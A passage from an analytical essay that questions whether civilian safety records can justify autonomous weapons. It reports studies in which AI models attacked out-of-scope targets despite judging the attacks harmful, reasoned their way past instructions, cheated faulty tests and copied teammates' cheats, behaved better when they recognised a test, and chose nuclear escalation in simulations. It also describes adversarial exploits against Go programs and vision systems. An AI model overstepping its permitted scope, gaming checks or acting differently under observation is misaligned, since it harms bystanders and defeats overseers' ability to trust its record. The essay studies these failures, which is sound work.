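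During that attack, the model's reasoning described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the progress summary Mythos 5 had been working from, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from each edited summary and, separately, asked it questions about the maintainer.

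After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

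Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, and they take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning".

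An army could easily test a language model by describing possible strikes and asking which would be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that its answers would predict what it would do partway through a long mission. Hartshorne and May had similarly tested children's moral knowledge separately from their behaviour, in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*.

The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. The table gives the proportion of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target.

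| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These figures weaken the same-developer version of the argument. Anthropic's models range from 0% to 60% and OpenAI's from 0% to 32%, so we can predict little about a model's behaviour from knowing who made it. Developers may also pass the same faults on from one model to another. Anthropic reviewed several separate incidents and found the same two faults at varying levels of severity: biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet, and a reckless willingness to do harm to complete a task.

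A low figure in the table does not always indicate good conduct. When GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently in a real exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that they tested only hacking exercises and relied heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

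### Cheating on a second problem

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured more directly whether bad conduct in one problem carries over to the next. For each programming problem, his AI agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

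In one experiment, agents worked on two problems in the same conversation. During the first problem, some had access to a record in which a teammate's cheat had passed, while the others had an empty record. During the second, all of them had an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier had access to the teammate's cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others.

When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance. So the carry-over seems to have depended mostly on the conversation the model was still working from. A military could perhaps limit it by starting a new session for every mission, but the agent would lose any useful experience it had gathered.

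The result covers only a move from one programming problem to another with the same kind of fault, which is closer to Waymo's move from Phoenix to Austin than to a move from driving to using force. Even among programming problems, behaviour differed widely. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose to 30% after three more rounds on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

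### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A few researchers have run simulations in which language models make decisions about the use of force. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 18 between different models and three in which a model played itself. On each turn, both players announced an intended action, then privately chose their actual one from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

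Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The most peaceful option any of them chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

The most important result for the argument from driving is that GPT-5.2 was restrained only in games without a deadline. It used battlefield nuclear weapons 17% of the time in those games and every time in games with a deadline. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Its good record failed to predict what it would do under time pressure, even though the system, the game and the decision were all the same kind as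 before.

Each model's percentages rest on only 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. He also assigned the leaders personalities and told the models that one leader was unpredictable, so a model may partly have been acting the role. A reckless move in a game is also weak evidence of what the same model would do with real weapons.

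The game also had a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents. This rule caused both of the all-out nuclear attacks attributed to GPT-5.2, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose the third all-out attack deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* argues that Payne's totals make the models look more aggressive than they were by including the accidents. This criticism is fair for all-out war, but accidents do much less to explain why the models used battlefield weapons so often. Payne told Axios that they did so "routinely" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The widely reported figure of 95%, which also appears in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, refers to nuclear threats, not attacks.

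Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger and simpler test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time.

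The models often gave different recommendations when asked the same question again. All five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43% of the time, though at least four agreed 67% of the time. The researchers caused some of this variation by using a setting that makes answers vary and by shuffling the options each time. Even so, a commander who liked a model's recommendation once would have learned little about what it would recommend next time.

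Jensen and colleagues also compared eight models across different kinds of decision, which is the closest thing in this research to a test of the relevance assumption for force. They found no significant difference within any of the 28 pairs of models on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, but they found one in 27 of the pairs on how far to escalate a crisis. Two models can therefore appear similar on one question of nuclear policy and differ on another, even though those questions have far more in common than driving and force do.

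Both studies are relevant to the same-system version of the argument, but they involve the kind of decisions that presidents and generals make, which are very different from those a drone that hunts tanks would make. Neither study compared models that have a safe record in civilian work with other models, so they don't show whether models with such a record are more restrained.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

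Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they train it on some and rely on it to behave well in the others. This works at least part of the time. The institute's exercises were new to Opus 5, but when it declined to attack, its reasoning was mostly that the target was out of scope or that an attack would do harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

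In Vaid's experiments, bad examples influenced agents more than good ones did. Seeing an accepted cheat made most agents cheat, but seeing honest work didn't have the opposite effect. In one experiment, no agent cheated with an empty record, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another, an honest agent's note explaining why it had given up barely changed how many agents copied an accepted cheat (78 of 84 with the note, compared with 81 without it).

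Warnings worked better. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 out of 84 to 18. In another experiment, one warning cut the number from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to two. But these agents had seen an unlabelled cheat. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A warning also may not count as good conduct spreading, since it repeats an instruction the agents already had.

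None of these experiments trained a model to behave well in one narrow task and then measured its behaviour in unrelated ones. Such an experiment would be the direct counterpart of the work on emergent misalignment, and the most relevant test of whether safe behaviour learned in civilian work carries over to weapons.

Opus 5.5 behaved well in two quite different tests. It never tried to deliver malicious code in the institute's exercises, and when Vaid showed it a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. We would expect this if good conduct were a general trait of some models. But this is only one model, and rankings can change between tests. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

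Opus 5.5's better results may also be partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. In the institute's tests, the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise this than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have an excellent test record, which would be a poor guide to what it would do in a war.

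## Opponents who look for the system's weaknesses

Hardly anyone on the road tries to make a Waymo crash, but enemy soldiers have a strong reason to make a weapon fail. An adaptive adversary is an opponent who studies a system and changes behaviour to make it fail. Such an opponent picks the change that does the most damage, whereas ordinary distribution shift, such as the first snow of winter, happens regardless of the system's weaknesses.

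### Average risk and worst-case risk

Suppose a weapon always fails in one rare situation and never fails in any other. If that situation comes up by chance once in 1,000 engagements, the weapon will fail on average once in 1,000 ordinary trials, which just meets the standard used earlier. But an opponent who has found the situation and can create it at will can make the weapon fail every time.

In general, let p(s) be the probability that situation s comes up by chance, and f(s) the probability that the system fails in it. Then

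average risk = the sum of p(s) × f(s) over all situations

worst-case risk = the largest f(s) among the situations an opponent can create.

In the example, the average risk is 0.001 and the worst-case risk is 1. A safety record estimates the average.

The opponent can raise the failure rate by controlling only some engagements. If he creates the bad situation in a proportion a of all engagements and the rest are left to chance, the failure rate is a + (1 − a)/1,000. If a is 5%, the rate is 5.1%, about 50 times the rate in the trials.

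A second weapon might fail at random once in 1,000 engagements, whatever the situation. Its record would look just like the first weapon's, but no opponent could raise its failure rate. More ordinary trials would not help tell the two weapons apart, so testers would have to search for the situation in which the first weapon fails, as an opponent would.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest measurements of this gap come from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opposing program by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The opposing program could query KataGo's response to any position but had no access to KataGo's internal workings.

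Their first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version that did not look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker, which learned an unrelated trick. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

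This second attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when the program examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions before each move, a search that can take over an hour. Yet the attackers played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat them.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99% for most of a typical lost game, and it often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Programming a weapon to hold fire when its confidence is low would not protect it against a trick like this, because its confidence would be high.

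Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since it became public in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary use had therefore provided almost no evidence about what a determined opponent could do to KataGo, despite providing a lot of evidence that it was strong.

An enemy usually can't practise against a weapon as freely as the researchers practised against KataGo unless he captures one, but he may not need that access to exploit its weaknesses. The ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained on. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the attack by studying the games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

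### Attempts to defend it

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring trick to the program's training. The original attacker soon stopped winning at most settings, but once the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the corrected program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence. They studied later versions of KataGo with more of the developer's extra training. They put a copy through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new tricks and the program learned to resist them. And they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. New attackers beat all three:

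| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The two attackers that beat the nine-round program differed from each other. The one that won 81% of games won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions, so the defences did help. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. But the program learned to resist the particular rings it had seen, and a ring of a slightly different shape could beat it again. Human players find all these rings about equally easy to deal with.

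A Go program should be easy to defend, since the game's rules are fixed and an opponent has only a limited set of moves. But Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only faces opponents that play as it does. A weapon's image classifier learns from labelled pictures instead, so these win rates don't carry over to it. However, both researchers and Marines have found ways to fool image classifiers too.

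### The Marines' test

In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a system for detecting people who approach a squad in a city (retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*). Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked up holding a small fir tree in front of him.

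This is an anecdote that a DARPA official told Scharre, and eight successes is a small number. Even if the eight attempts were independent, the system's true chance of detecting such a Marine could have been as high as 31%. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. The test is better evidence of how easily the system could be fooled. The Marines needed only a day and a box that any human sentry would have wondered about, and they did not need to know anything about the software.

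The system's mistakes were all missed detections, which endanger the squad but don't wrongfully harm anybody. An opponent may also want a weapon to attack the wrong target, either to waste its ammunition or because dead civilians would discredit the army that killed them. If he learns what the weapon will not attack, he can try to look like one of those things. The weapon's developers then have to choose between letting him escape and loosening the rules that protect people who really are harmless. Self-driving car companies rarely face that choice, because a car should avoid hitting anyone.

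### Camouflage and jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine now try to deceive machines as well as people. Photographs that appeared in mid-2026 showed Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes and swirls, even on the tyres, probably to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to recognise vehicles. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explained in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that painted trucks do not resemble the pictures used to train a drone's image classifier. He expected any one pattern to have "a brief shelf life", since developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. Russia could then change the paint. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* quotes a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, who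 said that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage".

It is unclear how well the paint works. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, points out that infrared cameras may be less affected, that the trucks are now far more conspicuous to people, and that developers could train drones to look for the stripes. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) also says the effect depends on the sensors, the algorithms and whether the drone has a thermal camera as well. This case does not test lethal authority either, because, according to Brave1, a human always authorises a strike.

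AI may even be helping armies find targets more than it helps them hide. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* reports that the camouflage researcher Alexander Schwegmann believes AI's ability to spot patterns is shifting the advantage back to detection. Saab sells camouflage, so it has a commercial interest in customers worrying about this. Scharre (2023), in *Hyperwar*, agrees that AI will make it harder to hide, so he expects armies to put more effort into deception.

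There are better numbers on jamming, though for a weapon without AI. The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. In *Too Critical to Fail*, Patt (2024) told a congressional subcommittee that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming. He credited the figures to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, a British defence institute. The size of the fall is better established than its speed. In the spoken version that Defense One (2024) reported, Patt said the fall took "a few months". Confidential Ukrainian assessments, described in a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal also ran, put the success rate below 10% after some months, and Ukraine then stopped using the shells.

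The Excalibur's record from its first few weeks was accurate, but an army that used it to predict the shell's later performance would have been badly wrong, even though neither the shells nor the task had changed.

### One discovery, many copies

An opponent who finds a weakness in one copy of a program has found it in all of them. The same uniformity makes a fleet of cars fail together, but an opponent can exploit it deliberately. Suppose it takes 1,000 attempts to discover a trick that defeats a drone. Against an army with 10,000 identical drones, that is one attempt for every ten drones the trick can defeat, and the trick may spread as fast as a soldier can describe it. A trick that fools one human sentry may fail on the next, who has different experience and may have heard about it.

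Speed makes this worse. If commanders take 30 minutes to notice that something is wrong, a squad that opens fire once every ten minutes will have made three mistakes by then, while a swarm that makes ten attacks a minute will have made 300. Commanders may take even longer to notice because a deceived system can report high confidence, as KataGo did.

An army can limit the damage by using several different systems, limiting how many attacks the weapons can make before a person reviews the results, or slowing the weapons down. Each measure reduces some of the speed and scale that made the weapons attractive.

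### Hostile people on the road

Defenders of the driving record can reply that roads have adversaries too. Pedestrians can step out in front of a robotaxi, and aggressive drivers can cut in, because they know it will brake. Vandals and pranksters may do worse. Waymo's 271 million miles presumably include many such encounters, so the record does show that its cars can cope with ordinary selfishness and mischief.

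But these people mostly want the car to stop or get out of the way, which is also the safe thing for it to do. Very few of them would gain from a crash, and none has an army's budget for finding out how to cause one. The record therefore can't show how safe the cars would be against an opponent with that motive and budget. Waymo's average may be so good partly because hardly anyone is trying to cause crashes. Wang and colleagues name autonomous vehicles among the systems in which failures like KataGo's could be dire.

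### Decoys fool soldiers too

In January 2026 a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, hit a fake Ukrainian F-16 fighter jet, and some Russians cheered, according to Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026). Ukrainian crews also build dummy Patriot air defence batteries, move the parts around as if they were real and tend to them after a strike so that the Russians think they hit a real battery. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* credits these methods with helping the real batteries survive for more than three years. By November 2024 more than half the drones Russia sent at Ukraine were unarmed decoys that looked just like armed drones on radar, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*.

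So it would be unfair to demand that a machine never be fooled. A fair test would compare how often it fails against the best tricks for fooling machines with how often soldiers fail against the best tricks for fooling soldiers. The machine could fail less often, for example because an opponent could not wear it down by keeping it awake.

We can't predict from average performance how a person or a machine will do against an opponent, because they are fooled by different things. The Go program KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversarial program that amateurs can beat. Zebra stripes on a truck may hide it from a classifier, but they make it stand out to a person. A person and a machine together are therefore harder to fool than either alone, provided the person really looks. Giving the machine lethal authority removes the person's check on each attack, so an opponent only has to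 fool the machine.

The drones in Schneider's question would have to be "actually better" than a tired human after the enemy has had time to study them.

### The opponent's costs and the developer's corrections

Opponents need resources to find and exploit a weakness. The ring attacker needed about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side. According to CEPA, a think tank, makers of battlefield decoys have to keep upgrading them, which pushes up the price. A new weapon may therefore work well until an opponent finds a weakness and has the resources to exploit it, which is a good reason not to assume the worst case from the first day.

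Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. An army that relies for a year on a safety record gathered during those two weeks is judging the weapon by its best performance.

Developers can respond by correcting the software, and doing so quickly seems to matter a great deal. Patt said that Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones reach an efficiency of about 50%, while those that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20%. Units with programmers may be better in other ways, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the ability to correct software quickly is the strongest reply to the argument from adaptive adversaries, because it shows that an army can stay effective even if its systems always have some weaknesses.

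This reply is weaker for an army that has to show its weapon rarely attacks the wrong people. Supporting a limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements takes 3,000 engagements without one. If the enemy adapts every two weeks and each correction produces a new version, the army would have to complete about 214 engagements a day to reach that number before the count went out of date. The delay also harms the people whom the weapon wrongly attacks before each correction arrives.

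### At sea and in the air

In some settings, an opponent has fewer ways to hide or to deceive the system. The open sea has no buildings or trees to hide behind, and at high altitude there are few objects that a missile could be mistaken for. Civilians are scarce in both places, although merchant ships and airliners pass through.

Deception still works in war. Britain's navy invented dazzle paint in 1917 to protect ships from submarines, and Newdick notes that Russia has more recently shaded its warships in Crimea to break up their outlines. The United States has given Ukraine a decoy that looks like a miniature cruise missile and is "likely to fool even sophisticated air defenses", according to H I Sutton's *Ukraine Decoy UAV*.

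The biggest difference between weapons is how much harm a mistake does. A ship's gun that shoots at a decoy far from any airliner wastes ammunition and may run out when the real missile comes, but it doesn't kill a bystander. A drone that attacks a decoy on a city street may kill everyone in the building next to it. A military could reasonably accept a much higher worst-case failure rate for the gun than for the drone, even if the two had identical records in trials.

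## Judgments about force that have no agreed right answer

A drone that attacks a decoy has plainly made a mistake. Many attacks in war are harder to judge, because people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the attack was wrong. Car crashes rarely cause this problem, because anyone would count an event that set off an airbag as a crash, and nobody wanted it to happen.

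On 9 May 2023 Israel killed three senior members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group, in attacks that also killed ten other people, including women and children. *Proportionality in Warfare* (Shapira and Shafran Gittleman, 2023) explains that the number of deaths does not settle whether these attacks were lawful. Lawfulness depends on how the civilian harm the attackers expected compares with the military benefit they expected, given what they knew when they decided. An attack that kills ten civilians may therefore be lawful, and one that kills nobody may be unlawful if the attackers expected it to kill fifty civilians for little military gain. To count wrongful attacks, we would need to know what the attackers expected and then decide how much harm was too much.

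### Three duties in the law of war

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must assume that they are.

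The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who compiled the customary law of war, found that long practice also makes this rule binding on countries in both civil and international wars.

The third duty is to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to check what they are attacking, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Queguiner points out that attackers have to take precautions even when the attack itself is lawful.

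Each rule combines questions of fact with judgments of value:

| Rule | Questions of fact | Judgments of value |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is that a rifle or a shovel? Is the truck carrying shells? | How much help to the fighters counts as taking a direct part? How much doubt is too much? |
| Proportionality | How many civilians would the attack probably kill? What would it achieve? | How many deaths would be excessive for that gain? |
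| Precautions | What other weapons or times are available, and whom would they harm? | How much extra risk or delay should the attacker accept to spare civilians? |

A better camera may show that a farmer is pointing out enemy positions to fighters, but somebody still has to decide whether that makes the farmer a lawful target.

Proportionality leaves the most questions open. *Collateral Kids* considers whether the law requires attackers to give more weight to the deaths of children than to those of adults. Geiss's *The Principle of Proportionality* describes considerable controversy over whether the safety of the attacker's own troops counts as part of the military advantage. The facts are also hard to judge, since the benefit of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the enemy does next. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*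 (2025) says that academics have written much more about civilian harm than about military advantage.

### How far experts agree

If trained people reached similar answers about proportionality, testers could use those answers to mark a machine's decisions. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Unreliable protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios.

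The researchers looked at whether people's answers converged, whether they changed when relevant facts changed, and whether they resisted bias. Academics and officers, unlike the public, were good at adjusting their answers to relevant facts, and they understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group's answers converged to a reasonable degree. Among both academics and officers, Americans and non-Americans differed considerably, and the Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than the American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the team had hoped experts would help it find the number that converts military value into permitted deaths, "but they couldn't".

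Two written scenarios are a limited test. A commander planning a real attack has maps, intelligence and a legal adviser, and usually has to accept or reject one strike rather than set a general limit. More information might bring people's answers closer together. Still, these participants were the kind of people an army would ask to label training data for a weapon, and they gave different answers to the same questions.

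*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, found that relevant facts did affect their judgments about targeted killings. So experts seem to agree about which facts should count, but not about how much. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes research in which people on the left and the right disagreed about acceptable civilian deaths, including during the outbreak of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. When the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their political allies either opposed such deaths or largely accepted them, participants changed their minds about what their allies thought but kept their own views. Telling labellers what other people think may therefore do little to make them agree.

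The most recent experiments, in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting tool. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. A reader who wrote a summary below Schneier's post added that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. A weapon trained on such approvals would therefore behave differently depending on who gave them.

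To deal with disagreement, lawyers consider what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, as Dorsey (2025) explains in *Proportionality under Pressure*. This standard works well for extreme cases, such as flattening a full hospital to kill one sniper. But if competent commanders disagree, as the officers in Statman and colleagues' experiment did, it allows a range of answers. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up to that experiment, proposes thinking about the commander's virtues instead. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would concentrate on how carefully an army prepares an attack and investigates it afterwards. Both ideas may improve how people decide, but neither gives testers a set of correct answers to score against.

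### Why there is no error rate

Developers measure an image classifier's error rate by comparing its answers with labels people gave the pictures. This works for tanks because someone can walk up to the vehicle and check whether the label is right. Nobody can check in the same way whether seven civilian deaths were too many.

Suppose an army has a list of 100 possible strikes on equally valuable targets. It expects five of them to kill one civilian each, five to kill two each, and so on, up to five that would kill 20 each. One expert would accept up to five civilian deaths per strike, and another up to 15. A weapon trained on the first expert's answers matches that expert on every strike but differs from the second on 50, so its error rate is 0% or 50%, depending on whose answers count as correct. A compromise weapon that accepts up to ten deaths per strike has an error rate of 25% by either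 expert's answers.

Doctors also disagree, for example about whether a scan shows cancer, but a biopsy often shows who was right. No such test exists for whether an attack was proportionate, because the attacker's duty depended on what seemed likely beforehand.

Testers could fairly count a weapon's mistakes in the half of the strikes on which the two experts agree. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, used a similar approach with three language models that have since been superseded. He ran 90 simulated crises and counted how often each model attacked civilian objects, which the law clearly forbids. All three did so. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. For the less clear cases, he measured how much civilian harm each model tolerated, without claiming to know the correct amount. He concluded that choosing between the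 models is partly a choice about which legal and moral risks to accept. Testers can use this approach to disqualify a weapon that breaks clear rules, but a weapon that passes may still act in ways that many officers would reject in the contested cases.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that human commanders have no error rate either, so the lack of agreed answers does not show that machines judge worse than people. Under premise 4, a system should get people's authority if it causes less wrongful harm than they do, but nobody can apply that test without agreement on which harm is wrongful. The experts can still agree on some comparisons. If a drone destroys the same tanks as an air strike and kills half as many civilians, both experts would prefer the drone. If it destroys more tanks but also kills more civilians, they may disagree again.

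Armies can get an error rate by setting their own limit on expected civilian deaths. Dorsey describes one such limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some of its allies have used. If the estimate for a strike is below the limit, officers may be able to approve it without asking a superior. An Israeli operator told +972 Magazine that the limit in Gaza was 20 civilians for anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform.

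Testers could count how often a weapon broke such a limit, but they would be measuring obedience. If the army lowered the limit from 20 to five, many attacks that had counted as correct would count as errors, although the weapon had done nothing differently. The limit was also meant to determine who must approve a strike, and a strike below it can still be unlawful. Dorsey worries that commanders will forget this and rubber-stamp any strike below the limit.

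A model that agrees with the chosen labels in a test may not agree with them outside it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) compared how 20 models judged military scenarios when they were and weren't told that researchers were testing their alignment, meaning whether their behaviour fits human values. When told, 19 of the models gave less weight to an operation's chance of success. Twelve gave more weight to civilian deaths, but eight gave less. An army that had checked a model's judgments in an announced test would not know how the model weighed these factors in the field.

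### The side that fired keeps the records

Some attacks would clearly be wrongful if everyone knew the facts, but people often do not know them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says doubts regularly arise about whether civilian harm from a particular attack was lawful. Nasu (2025) points out that civilian deaths alone do not prove that anyone aimed at civilians. Shapira and Shafran Gittleman add that the information needed to judge an attack is often classified. The army that fired usually has the video, the intelligence and the estimate of expected deaths, and it has an interest in how the attack is judged.

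Waymo also has an interest in its record, but outsiders keep records of crashes, and researchers can correct for unreported ones. In a war, nobody knows how large the equivalent correction should be.

A weapon's recorded rate of wrongful attacks could be far below its true rate. If it makes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrongful, and investigators find out about only five, its recorded rate is 0.5% instead of 2%. An army could also make its record look better by relabelling the dead. If it counts every man of fighting age near a target as a fighter, it records fewer civilian deaths even though the attacks kill the same people.

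### One fighter in a hundred people

Some of the difficulty is about facts rather than values. According to Adams, most practitioners would say that commanders struggle with uncertain facts more often than with proportionality. A machine that was better at telling fighters from civilians could therefore prevent many wrongful deaths, and testers can measure how accurately it does this. But a high accuracy figure can be very misleading when fighters are rare.

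Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 10 are fighters and 990 are civilians. Its classifier is right 99% of the time about each group, so it correctly flags about 10 fighters and wrongly flags about 10 civilians. If the drone attacks everyone it flags, about half of those it attacks will be civilians.

The result depends heavily on how many fighters there are:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
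|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 91% |

The classifier is 99% accurate in every row. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would find that only 1% of its flags were wrong, but an army could then use it in a town where half of its flags would be wrong.

To keep wrongful flags to one in 1,000 in the town with 10 fighters, the classifier could mistake only about one civilian in 100,000 for a fighter. By the rule of three, testers would have to run it on about 300,000 civilians without a mistake to be 95% confident that its error rate was that low.

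A second check helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two such classifiers, each 99% accurate, would both flag about 9.8 of the 10 fighters but only 0.1 of the 990 civilians. But a second look at the same blurred picture will probably repeat the error, because a shovel that resembled a rifle the first time still resembles one. Seeing the person fire, for example, would be more independent evidence. A human sentry who was right 99% of the time and shot everyone who looked like a fighter would hit as many civilians as a machine relying on one such classifier.

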